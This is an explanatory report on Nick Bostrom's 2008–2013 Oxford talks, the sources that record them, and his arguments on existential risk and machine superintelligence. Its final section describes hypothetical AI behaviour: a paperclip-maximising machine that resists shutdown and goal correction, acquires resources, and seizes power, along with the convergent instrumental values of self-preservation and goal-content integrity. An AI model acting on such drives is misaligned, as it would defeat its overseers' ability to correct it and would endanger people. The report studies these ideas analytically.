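# Nick Bostrom's Oxford talks on existential risk and superintelligence, 2008–2013

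## The institute, the talks and what survives of them

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. He came to philosophy with a background in physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic. The university's profile *Professor Nick Bostrom* lists existential risk first among the five areas of his best-known work, ahead of the simulation argument, which concerns the chance that we live in a computer simulation.

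Between 2008 and 2013 Bostrom spoke on the record about human extinction, the long-term future and machine superintelligence to conference delegates, alumni, students and interviewers. Nobody planned these appearances as a series, and the recordings are spread across several websites. The main surviving records are nine recordings, one long transcript and a few short reports by other people. The later appearances overlapped with his writing of *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, the book that made him widely known in 2014.

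### The institute, the School and the Programme

James Martin, a writer and consultant on information technology, funded Bostrom's institute. According to the journalist Tom Ough in *The Misfit Prodigy*, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest benefaction in the University's history, and a small portion of it paid for the institute. Martin also paid to found the James Martin 21st Century School, which brings together research groups from across the University to work on the problems of the century. The institute belonged to both the School and the Faculty of Philosophy.

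Bostrom wrote on the Future of Humanity Institute's first web page that the institute aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". He listed four research programmes: global catastrophic risks, maximising human potential, the ethics of human enhancement, and the impacts of future technologies. Artificial intelligence came under the last programme, alongside molecular manufacturing, as an example of a radical technology.

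The institute had three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years, according to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg worked there and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. Much of the early research concerned human enhancement, and he admits that staff sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. AI became central late and partly by accident. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. An early manuscript circulated in January 2011 at the institute's first conference explicitly about AI, so Bostrom was already well into the book when he lectured on controlling a superintelligence in 2011 and 2012.

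The School adopted the shorter name Oxford Martin School in the summer of 2010, according to its *2010M Newsletter* (2010), and launched it formally at the Royal Society in London on 27 September. Martin had issued a $50 million matched-funding challenge in 2009. According to Oxford Podcasts' *Oxford Martin School*, thirty donors met it and nineteen new research programmes followed. The University's podcast site now files some of Bostrom's 2008 recordings under the new name, although they predate it.

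In 2011 the renamed School funded a second body under Bostrom's direction, the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. Its members tried to look thirty to fifty years ahead, studying machine superintelligence in detail and human enhancement, synthetic biology and surveillance more broadly. The Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* dates the grant from 2011 to 2015, whereas Sandberg records £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, on top of £1.3 million that the School had given the institute directly since 2006. Perhaps one counts from the award and the other from the spending. By Sandberg's figures the School, including the Programme, supplied 60 per cent of the institute's income up to 2016. Most of the talks Bostrom gave in these years were not School lectures, though the close financial ties make them easy to mistake for School lectures.

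The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, nine years after the Programme ended. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. That statement and Sandberg's history both give the institute's side of the dispute.

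### Three terms

Bostrom's clearest spoken definition of *existential risk* comes from an interview with Jill Stuart of the journal *Global Policy* and appears in the Oxford Martin School's *The Possibility of Existential Threat* (2012). He told her that an existential risk either causes the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically" destroys our future potential for desirable development. (The School's page has "earth ridden or intelligent life", almost certainly a mishearing of "Earth-originating intelligent life", the phrase in his papers.) The second half of the definition matters as much as the first because it includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose the chance of anything much better. Bostrom also told Stuart that existential risk has never happened in human history. This was imprecise, since the risk may have existed throughout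 that history even though no existential *catastrophe* has happened.

*Global catastrophic risk* is a broader term than existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute used it on its 2008 conference website for risks that "seriously threaten human well-being on a global scale", from volcanic eruptions and pandemics to nuclear accidents and worldwide tyranny. Such catastrophes have happened many times, even counting only those that killed more than ten million people. The institute's list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion and the two world wars, none of which was existential, because humanity came through them all.

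A *superintelligence* is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom had written about the idea since the late 1990s, but when someone at a meeting in October 2011 asked him for a precise definition of machine intelligence or superintelligence, he said there was none and called "human-level intelligence" a vague term too.

### The recordings

The table lists the nine recordings in order, with the School's 2014 book talk as an end point. The lengths come from the University's podcast site, and a dash marks a recording the site does not carry. "By" marks the earliest known posting date where nobody noted the recording date.

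| Date | Title or occasion | Setting | Length | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2008 | Introduction to the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference | Saïd Business School, Oxford | 15:38 | Description only |
| By 31 August 2008 | Interview with Oliver Lewis on global catastrophic risk and simulation theory | "Interviews with Oxonians", a University podcast series | 25:08 | Description only |
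| By 10 October 2008 | Institute showcase, also titled "The future of humanity" | James Martin 21st Century School | 12:02 | Title only |
| 2010 | "The Future of Humanity" | University Alumni Weekend | 46:09 | Description only |
| 14–17 January 2011 | "Superintelligence: The Control Problem" | Winter Intelligence Conference, Oxford | – | One sentence in a conference report |
| 10 October 2011 | Questions and answers | Oxford Transhumanists | – | Long transcript |
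| By 26 July 2012 | Interview with Jill Stuart | *Global Policy* | – | Two quoted sentences |
| 8 December 2012 | "The Superintelligence Control Problem" | AGI-12 conference, St Anne's College | – | Press report |
| By 26 March 2013 | "The End of Humanity" | TEDxOxford | – | Short summary |
| 13 October 2014 | Talk on *Superintelligence* | Oxford Martin School | 1:11:53 | Announcement only |

The showcase is the only one of the nine recordings before the book talk that the School produced. Oxford Podcasts' *Showcase* (2008) places it in a run of similar items on the School's other institutes.

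Three more talks come from conferences that the institute hosted elsewhere in Oxford. Bostrom opened the first, in July 2008, where specialists compared dangers ranging from comets to nuclear terrorism. The second, the Winter Intelligence Conference of January 2011, met at St Catherine's and Jesus Colleges, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011*. Bostrom gave the third talk, the December 2012 keynote, at AGI-12, the fifth annual meeting of researchers who want to build artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with the all-round ability of a human. The institute attached its own conference on the risks, AGI-Impacts, on 10 and 11 December. Vincent Müller, who organised AGI-Impacts with Bostrom, notes in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014) that Bostrom spoke at the main AGI meeting. He was therefore speaking to people who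 were trying to build the technology he was warning about, but they were hardly hostile, since most of the 150 or so participants stayed for the sessions on risk.

Neither the School nor the institute was responsible for the other five. Oxford Podcasts' *Nick Bostrom on Global Catastrophic Risk and Simulation Theory* (2008) credits the Lewis interview to the University's IT Services. The Alumni Office released the 2010 talk. The Oxford Transhumanists, a group interested in using technology to extend human capacities, held the question session of October 2011. *Global Policy* conducted its own interview, and the School only posted it. Students ran TEDxOxford as an independent event under licence from the TED conference, as PhilVideos' *The end of humanity* explains.

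These nine are a small remnant of a great deal of talking. The Future of Humanity Institute's list of its researchers' media appearances has well over a hundred entries, many with a month and no year. A further filmed conversation is online too: IEET's *Video Interview of Nick Bostrom by Adam Ford* (2013) consists of the recording and a short biography, with nothing about where or when Ford made it. (IEET is the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom co-founded.)

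The Oxford Martin School hosted the October 2014 book talk together with the institute and the Programme, streamed it live on YouTube and followed it with a signing and drinks. According to the announcement's summary of the book, humans owe their dominant position to their brains, so the fate of the gorillas now depends more on us than on the gorillas. A machine that surpassed us in general intelligence could put us in the gorillas' place, and our one advantage is that we make the first move. The summary is good evidence of what the book argues but rather weaker evidence of what Bostrom said that evening.

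### Wrong dates and repeated titles

Anyone who cites these recordings from the podcast site is likely to misdate them, because the site shows the date each file was added. Oxford Podcasts' *Introduction to the Global Catastrophes Risk Conference 2008* (2009) is dated 17 August 2009, thirteen months after Bostrom spoke, although the institute's conference website had announced in May 2009 that videos were up. The showcase is dated 15 December 2008 on the podcast site, but 10 October in the Oxford Martin School's *The future of humanity* (2008). The School's video page for the book talk, *Superintelligence* (2014), is dated the day after the talk, while Oxford Podcasts' *Superintelligence* (2015) is dated four months later, on 17 February 2015. Oxford Podcasts' *The Future of Humanity* (2010) has an upload date of 25 October, and the talk is identified only as part of that year's Alumni Weekend.

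Oxford Podcasts' list of episodes under Bostrom's name, *Nick Bostrom*, is also misleading in other ways. Two of its eight entries are the Lewis interview, under different dates, and a third is a lecture by Thomas Homer-Dixon on governance in turbulent times. The programme for the 2008 conference listed twenty-one lectures besides the opening and closing words, but Oxford Podcasts' *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference 2008* has only six of them, plus Bostrom's introduction.

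The first videos the institute released of the December 2012 conference on AI gave the year as 2013 in their opening credits. A reader pointed this out under the forum post *[Link] 2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*, and the institute promised to correct them. One copy of Bostrom's keynote that is still online, IEET's *The SuperIntelligence Control Problem* (2013), appeared later, on 30 June. The talk took place on Saturday 8 December 2012, and the schedule in PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* lists Bostrom from 1:30 to 2:30 pm.

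Titles, like dates, are an unreliable way to identify the talks, because Bostrom reused them. The control problem is his name for the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence is safe and does what its makers want. He lectured under that heading at least three times, in January 2011, at Balliol College on 26 October 2011, and in December 2012. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) lists the Balliol talk, given to a student society for philosophy, politics and economics, but does not mention a recording. Bostrom also used the title "The future of humanity" for both the 2008 showcase and the alumni talk, one of which was almost four times as long as the other. Talks that share a title may differ, so it would be rash to fill the gaps in one from another.

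### What exists in writing

Little new text has appeared since. As of March 2026, the podcast site offered captions for only one of Bostrom's episodes, a 2011 interview on status quo bias and the enhancement of intelligence, which is outside the scope of this report. Anyone who wants to know what he said in the 2008 recordings, the alumni talk and the book talk has to listen to them. His papers from the same years are good evidence of what he thought, but they don't show which of those ideas he chose to present to alumni on a weekend visit.

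The great exception is the meeting of 10 October 2011. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the institute, posted the video on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, under the heading *New Q&A by Nick Bostrom*. One reader volunteered to type it out, and others were grateful, because the sound was poor. The transcriber edited lightly for readability and put question marks after doubtful words. Readers then sent in corrections. Where the first version had "a wise single form", one of them suggested "wise singleton", and the difference is not trivial: a singleton, in Bostrom's vocabulary, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The transcript deserves trust on the run of an argument and a little less on any particular word. It also catches Bostrom answering questions he had not chosen, including whether a donor should give to his institute or to its American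 counterpart, the Singularity Institute. (He declined to pick.)

The written evidence is much thinner for the two conference lectures on the control problem. The forum post *January 2011 Oxford Intelligence Conference videos online* shows that someone filmed the first lecture and posted it online. The conference report quoted in *[Link] Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference* describes its content in a single sentence, reporting that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, discussed the foresight needed to reach safe and beneficial AI. *Can We Control Superior Artificial Intelligence?*, an article in the electronics magazine Elektor, reports the 2012 keynote at some length but does not always distinguish Bostrom's claims from the reporter's own gloss.

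The TEDxOxford talk has the most misleading source of all. 33rd Square's blog post *The End of Humanity* (2013) describes Bostrom comparing the scant academic work on existential risk with the literature on snowboarding and dung beetles, which does sound like part of the talk. But the two sentences the post puts in quotation marks, on the enormous expected value of small reductions in risk, appear word for word in the abstract of his paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published the same year. The blogger probably copied them from there.

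## The case for putting extinction risk first

Bostrom argued that anyone who wants to help humanity as a whole should worry first about the risks that could end it. He first sorted risks by how many people they would affect and how badly. He then claimed that the largest risks are man-made and have enough in common that researchers should compare them. Finally, he argued that so many people could live after us that even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth a great deal. He had developed most of this argument by 2006, when he spoke at the Singularity Summit, an American conference on the future of machine intelligence. The reports of what he said in Oxford in 2008 cover only the middle of the argument, and the full calculation comes from a 2013 paper.

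### Scope and intensity

Bostrom told the 2006 audience to judge a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (IEET, 2007) shows him plotting scope and intensity on a grid. A stolen car is an endurable personal risk, while a fatal accident or a life sentence is a "terminal" one, because it ends a life or permanently wrecks it. He called the four boxes towards the upper right global catastrophic risks, and used "existential risk" for the box in the far corner, which is terminal for everyone and for all later generations.

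The later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), renamed the worst level of harm "crushing" and divided the longest scope in two. The examples below come from the preprint (Bostrom, 2012).

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | One original Picasso destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |
| Trans-generational | One species of beetle lost | Global dark age | Ageing |
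| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

In 2006 "transgenerational" meant permanent, so ageing counted as only global because a later generation might cure it. The extra row covers harms that last for many generations and then end. A thousand-year dark age is not existential if people eventually recover from it.

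The grid leaves out probability. It ranks extinction above a recession only if the two are equally likely, which they aren't, so the rest of the case depends on estimates of likelihood and of how much would be lost in an extinction.

### Oxford, July 2008

Ronald Bailey covered the Future of Humanity Institute's conference of 17 to 20 July for the American magazine Reason and disclosed that the institute was paying his travel expenses. In his dispatch, *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, he reported that Bostrom spoke on the opening evening, before the keynote by the former diplomat Sir Crispin Tickell. The programme lists only Tickell for that evening and schedules Bostrom's introductory words for ten the next morning. Bailey refers to the lectures "tomorrow", so he evidently wrote that night, and Bostrom probably spoke twice. If so, the surviving recording may be of a different speech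 from the one Bailey heard.

According to Bailey, Bostrom's good news was that no existential catastrophe had happened: "Not one. Yet." But 99.9 per cent of all species are extinct, and the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 73,000 years ago may have left fewer than 500 fertile women among our ancestors, though Bailey notes that some researchers disagree. Still, Bostrom said that the greatest dangers, the existential risks, all originate from human beings. The examples Bailey reports are nuclear war, biotech plagues and nanotechnology arms races, and do not include AI. Most of these dangers were decades away, which left time to prepare.

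Bostrom argued in 2006 that natural hazards such as volcanoes and asteroids are unlikely to wipe out our species in the next hundred years, because we have survived them for hundreds of thousands. We have no such record with engineered viruses. The inference is sound but a little weaker than it looks, because any species that can inspect its own record must have survived so far. Bostrom concedes in a note to the 2013 paper that this selection effect, the "anthropic shadow", weakens the argument. The Toba eruption also weakens it, though one near miss in some 700 centuries would still be a low rate.

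Bostrom put extinction risk first but did not dismiss present-day problems. He said that people are safer from small and medium threats than ever before, and that average life expectancy has risen from 18 years in the Bronze Age to 64. He also reminded his listeners that infectious diseases kill 15 million people a year and cardiovascular diseases 18 million.

According to Bailey, Bostrom gave three reasons for covering dangers as different as comets and terrorism in one conference. First, the dangers share causal mechanisms. A supervolcano, an asteroid strike and a nuclear war, for example, could each cool the whole planet. Second, studying them raises similar problems of method. Third, setting priorities among them requires comparing them.

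He drew practical conclusions on Monday 21 July, at a workshop for academics and policymakers in the James Martin 21st Century School. Tickell chaired it, and his assistant paraphrased the discussion in *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Bostrom judged the risk of biological terrorism moderate but rising, since the spread of machines that copy DNA would make it easier to recreate smallpox or invent new viruses. He wanted countries to commit seriously to regulating transfers of biotechnology. He also called for secure uranium stores and renewed disarmament talks. His most general proposal was to stockpile more food and supplies, which would help after a crop disease, a nuclear war or anything else that disrupted trade. He also warned that governments can overreact, since the response to a terrorist attack that killed few people might kill ten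 times as many.

The food stocks are the best support for the argument from shared causes, because one precaution covers several disasters. The argument works less well for the dangers Bostrom ranked highest, since stored food is no defence against a hostile superintelligence. AI was also a minor topic that week. Only one of the twenty-one lectures was about it, and the list of topics in Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) omits it. By 2013 Bostrom feared that new money for the field would go to minor risks that established disciplines already knew how to study, or to catastrophes that involve little or no existential risk.

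### What the participants expected

Participants at the conference filled in an informal questionnaire with their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median answers but not the number of people who replied.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
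| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

In the row for AI, the median is the same for extinction as for a billion deaths, whereas it falls a hundredfold for a natural pandemic and tenfold for nuclear war. The typical respondent apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone.

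If the eight risks are independent, the chance of escaping them all is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997, or about 0.836. The chance of extinction from these risks is therefore about 16 per cent, which leaves about three points of the overall 19 per cent for dangers not on the list. Respondents suggested several, including totalitarian world government, asteroids and physics experiments.

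The fit is only a rough check, because the categories overlap. Every nuclear war is also a war, and nanotech weapons might well kill people in a war. Medians also can't be combined like one person's probabilities, since the median respondent on pandemics need not be the median respondent on AI. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some of them meant zero.

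People who attend a conference on catastrophe are not a random sample, and Bostrom later wrote that their views were not necessarily representative of experts at large. In 2006 he had said that the published estimates, including his own, were "really grabbed from a hat", and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. A more recent estimate, Toby Ord's 2020 figure of 16.6 per cent, looks similar. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of Bostrom's argument, cites it in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). But it is one man's judgement and covers existential catastrophe as a whole, and it is hardly independent, since Ord was an associate of Bostrom's institute and spoke at the 2008 conference.

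*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) still cites the survey, along with Ord, for the view that AI is the leading source of existential risk this century. But in the survey, AI only ties with nanotech weapons for first place.

### Four long-run futures

How much humanity would lose by going extinct depends on what would happen otherwise. *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which Bostrom circulated in 2007, sorts the possibilities into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. By "posthuman" he means a level of technology or wealth that radically changes the human condition, for instance by greatly extending lives. It need not involve altering human biology.

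Bostrom thinks the two middle futures, a permanent plateau and an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, are unstable. For the cycle to continue for ever, something must make civilisation collapse every time without ever killing everyone. Each cycle also brings some chance of ending the pattern through posthumanity or extinction. If that chance were 1 per cent, the pattern would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500 cycles. A permanent plateau would also need a cause. No physical law seems to impose one, and a decision to stop technological development would have to bind every country for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom thinks the plateau is slightly more likely than endless collapse because a very stable regime with powerful surveillance might prevent further change.

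The remaining possibilities are extinction and posthumanity, whose cumulative probabilities both rise with time. Bostrom adds that the next few centuries may be a critical phase, and much of the later dispute depends on this idea. A civilisation that survived them might have superintelligent advice and colonies on many planets, and it would already have survived the most dangerous inventions. Its risk of extinction might then fall very low and stay there.

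Oxford Podcasts describes the 2010 alumni talk in one sentence, as covering scenarios from total extinction to post-humanity. These are the first and last of the paper's four scenarios, so Bostrom may well have used the same four in the talk, but it is unclear from the description whether he discussed the other two, collapse and plateau.

### The value of a small reduction

The 2013 paper estimates how much of the future is at stake, starting from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit saw a bigger difference between the second and third outcomes than between the first and second, because only the third would prevent all future human history.

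Bostrom then assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Suppose a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. At a hundred years each, that makes

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸. Cutting the risk of losing that future by this much is therefore worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or, as Bostrom puts it, a hundred times a million.

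He calls this the most conservative of his estimates because it leaves out space colonies and minds that run on computers. Including both raises the estimate to 10⁵² lives. He writes that even if that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His own inputs give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰, so he understated the result by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't weaken his case, but it suggests how hard it is for anyone to grasp numbers this large.

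From these sums he derives maxipok, a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction altogether, so under maximin we would plan for it as a certainty and, in his words, "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". He also says maxipok is not absolutely valid, since there are other moral ends.

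An outcome is not OK if humanity goes extinct, stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reaches it well but later ruins its prospects.

Bostrom had already made the central claim in 2006, when he said that reducing existential risk by even "the tiniest, tiniest amount" was arguably worth more than anything else one could do, at least on some sort of utilitarian view. He thought people neglect such risks partly because they have a poor intuition for large numbers. In an experiment he described, people offered on average $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

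### Objections and replies

This kind of multiplication can justify almost anything. If an outcome is valuable enough, a strict maximiser of expected value must let a billion people die to raise its probability by 10⁻²⁰. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and some would rather give up the rule than accept that conclusion. Bostrom admits in a note that extremely small chances and infinite values raise unresolved problems, and he sets them aside. His other figures suggest a partial reply. If the risk this century is 10 to 20 per cent, a serious worldwide effort might cut it by one percentage point, which is not a tiny change. This reply works better for governments than for a single donor, who may well change the risk by no more than a millionth of a percentage point.

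A second objection rests on a common view that we have reason to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people, and that those who are never born lose nothing. If only the eight billion people alive now count, reducing extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 80 lives in expectation, not the hundred million in Bostrom's calculation. Bostrom replies that extinction would still be terrible because it would end what the philosopher Robert Adams called the shared project of humanity's future, frustrate many strong preferences, and betray a duty to hand on what our ancestors left us. These are good reasons to prevent extinction, but none of them makes the expected value of doing so astronomically large. Without that, work on extinction risk has to compete on cost-effectiveness with malaria nets, which can save a life for about $5,000 on an estimate Thorstad quotes.

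Thorstad accepts Bostrom's ethics but disputes his arithmetic. Extinction risk recurs in every century, and a billion years is ten million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving them all, humanity would need to reduce its risk to about 1.8 in a million per century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the survey's estimate for this century. (Thorstad prints 1.6, but the equation gives 1.8.) Even a tiny reduction in the total risk over that period would therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, and most of those centuries are beyond our control.

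If we instead reduce the risk only in our own century, and the risk in each later century stays constant at *r*, humanity can expect about (1 − *r*)/*r* further centuries, or four if *r* is 20 per cent. The table uses Bostrom's figure of a billion lives per century. The middle column follows Thorstad's estimates. The last column is 10⁻⁸ times a billion, divided by *r*, except in the bottom row, which uses Bostrom's own calculation.

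| Risk per century | Expected future lives | Lives gained by cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 × 10⁹ | 50 |
| 1% | about 10¹¹ | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | about 10¹² | 10,000 |
| None | 10¹⁶ | 100,000,000 |

The more dangerous the world permanently is, the less value there is in making one century safer, because something else will probably kill us soon afterwards. Pessimism about the risk is usually part of the case for acting, but here it weakens that case. Thorstad adds that the population may never stay near a billion for so long. He cites a projection that only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman.

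But the risk may not stay constant, and Bostrom's idea of a critical phase gives reasons why. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) gives a 10 per cent chance that humanity can reach a state of almost no risk, and another 10 per cent that nothing else kills us on the way. Together, these estimates reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of only a hundred. On Bostrom's conservative figure, cutting extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ would still be worth a million lives. To get back down to fifty, one would have to put the chance of lasting safety at about one in two million, and it's hard to see what could justify an estimate that low.

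This seems right, but it changes the argument. Bostrom presented his 10¹⁶ as a cautious minimum that needed no speculative technology. The estimate now depends on a forecast that humanity will become almost perfectly safe, perhaps with help from the same machines that threaten it. One commenter on the post objects that this extra premise will put off anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible. Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to a small chance of infinite value, which is a worse argument. As another commenter points out, every action has some such chance, so the appeal cannot favour one action over another.

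People who share Bostrom's concern for the far future have also criticized maxipok. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that the rule makes sense only if likely futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. In their summary, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, they point out that values, institutions and distributions of power could become fixed this century, and that we could improve what gets fixed without preventing any catastrophe. A reader replied in the summary's forum discussion that most bad outcomes of this kind would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it might have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway.

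Bostrom's definition is broad enough to allow that reply, but his paper also supports the critics. He writes that even a slightly more efficient use of humanity's long-term potential might be well worth a temporary loss of welfare. If so, the differences between OK outcomes can be enormous, and maxipok leaves them out.

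## Why a superintelligent machine would be dangerous

Participants at the 2008 conference ranked superintelligent AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. Bostrom gave his fullest surviving spoken explanation of why a superintelligent machine would kill people to the Oxford Transhumanists in October 2011. He argued that intelligence brings power, and that a powerful machine with almost any goal would have reasons to act against us. He made this argument in pieces over an hour of questions and answers.

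### From brains to power

Machines already beat people at arithmetic and chess. Bostrom said the interesting point would come when they matched people in general intelligence, or perhaps only in engineering intelligence, the ability to program creatively and design new systems. A machine that could only do engineering could still build itself the abilities it lacked, such as a poetry module or a social skills module. The threshold may therefore be lower than "human level" suggests, since a machine that could not hold a conversation could still reach it.

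One questioner doubted that cleverness alone was dangerous, because a program on a computer has no easy way to get resources. Bostrom replied that humans dominate the planet because of their brains. They don't have especially strong muscles, sharp teeth or poison glands, but they can invent bulldozers to do the work of muscles and organise themselves into complicated societies. He said no large mammal challenges humans, though he admitted that bacteria may be dominant in their own domains.

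Our brains are not very different from those of other animals, and a few small changes in our ancestors a couple of million years ago may account for our whole advantage over them. If so, a machine that surpassed us by only as much as we surpass chimpanzees might gain a similar advantage over us. Bostrom also expected that minds much more capable than ours were possible. The best human minds do far better than the average, and he thought it would be an amazing coincidence if they had reached the limit of what technology could achieve. When someone objected that a machine would have no hands, he answered that other people have hands, and a persuasive machine could get them to act for it.

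This analogy rests on a single case, and Bostrom offered it only to show what is possible "prima facie". Its weak point is that people had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they had bulldozers. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) separates intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of artefacts. If our power comes mostly from accumulated technique, a clever machine without it would be no more powerful than a clever cave-dweller. But the machine could learn from everything we have written down. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) adds that it could copy itself at almost no cost wherever there was hardware to run on. The objection therefore suggests that a machine would gain power more slowly, but gives little reason to think it wouldn't gain power at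 all.

### Why almost any goal would do harm

The machine's power would matter less if it wanted nothing that harmed us. A student asked Bostrom whether one could control an AI by instilling neuroses, much as upbringing stops adults from wetting themselves in public. Bostrom doubted it, because anyone with a phobia would press a button that removed it, and a machine able to reprogram itself could remove its neuroses just as easily. But it would have no reason to remove its top-level goal, because it uses that goal to decide which changes to make to itself.

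He had made the same point in 2003 by comparing the machine to a person, saying that someone who seeks to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend. He found this reassuring then, because a machine that started out friendly would stay friendly. In 2011 he stressed that a powerful machine with unfriendly values would resist correction for the same reason.

Protecting one's goals is one of the *convergent instrumental values*, the intermediate aims that serve almost any final goal. Bostrom named five of them in 2011. He used the same five, in the same order, as headings in his paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), published seven months later, and in the chapter of the same title in *Superintelligence* (chapter 7). The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already drawn up such a list in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems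 of any design would show certain "drives" unless their designers explicitly counteracted them.

| Bostrom's spoken list, 2011 | Headings in the 2012 paper and 2014 book | Nearest of Omohundro's drives |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Self-preservation | Self-protection |
| Protection of the goal system from corruption | Goal-content integrity | Protecting the utility function from modification |
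| Intelligence amplification | Cognitive enhancement | Self-improvement |
| Technology perfection | Technological perfection | Efficient use of resources |
| Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition | Acquiring resources |

The match with Omohundro is loosest in the fourth row. He presented his paper at the first AGI conference, in Memphis in March 2008, according to *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). In the 2012 paper, Bostrom credits Omohundro with "pioneering" work but avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He remarks that filing a tax return serves many human aims, yet nobody has a drive to do it. In his slides *What if we succeed*, Sandberg calls the claim that generic motivations are unfriendly the "Omohundro-Yudkowsky hypothesis".

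Bostrom's standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the 2003 paper, a well-meaning team builds it but makes a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine would make fewer paperclips if people switched it off or gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to stop them from doing either. It would make more with greater intelligence, better technology and more raw material, and Bostrom told the students that planets, the solar system and the galaxy could all become paperclips. The machine would be dangerous even if it never hated people, because they would be in its way and it wouldn't care about them.

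To use invented figures, suppose the machine expects to make a billion paperclips (10⁹) if it keeps serving its makers, 10²⁰ if it seizes power, and none if it tries and fails. By its own standard, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 10⁹ ÷ 10²⁰, or one in a hundred billion. Philosophers call this willingness to give up a sure gain for a tiny chance of a vastly larger one fanaticism. If its chance is lower than that, the machine will cooperate. Bostrom warns in the 2012 paper against taking such good behaviour as a guarantee of safety, since it lasts only as long as cooperation serves the machine's goals.

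A limited goal may not remove the danger. Bostrom says in a note that a machine told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then gather more and more resources to check that it had made 32. He adds that it would do this only if gathering the resources had no relevant downside and no other action had a higher expected value. A machine that is already almost certain of success has very little to gain from fighting its makers, so the argument is much weaker for limited goals than for unlimited ones.

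### Intelligence without wisdom

A machine intelligent enough to see that turning people into paperclips is wrong might do it anyway. A student asked Bostrom whether we would still have to worry if wrong acts were irrational. He said we would, because the machine might not care about being rational in that sense.

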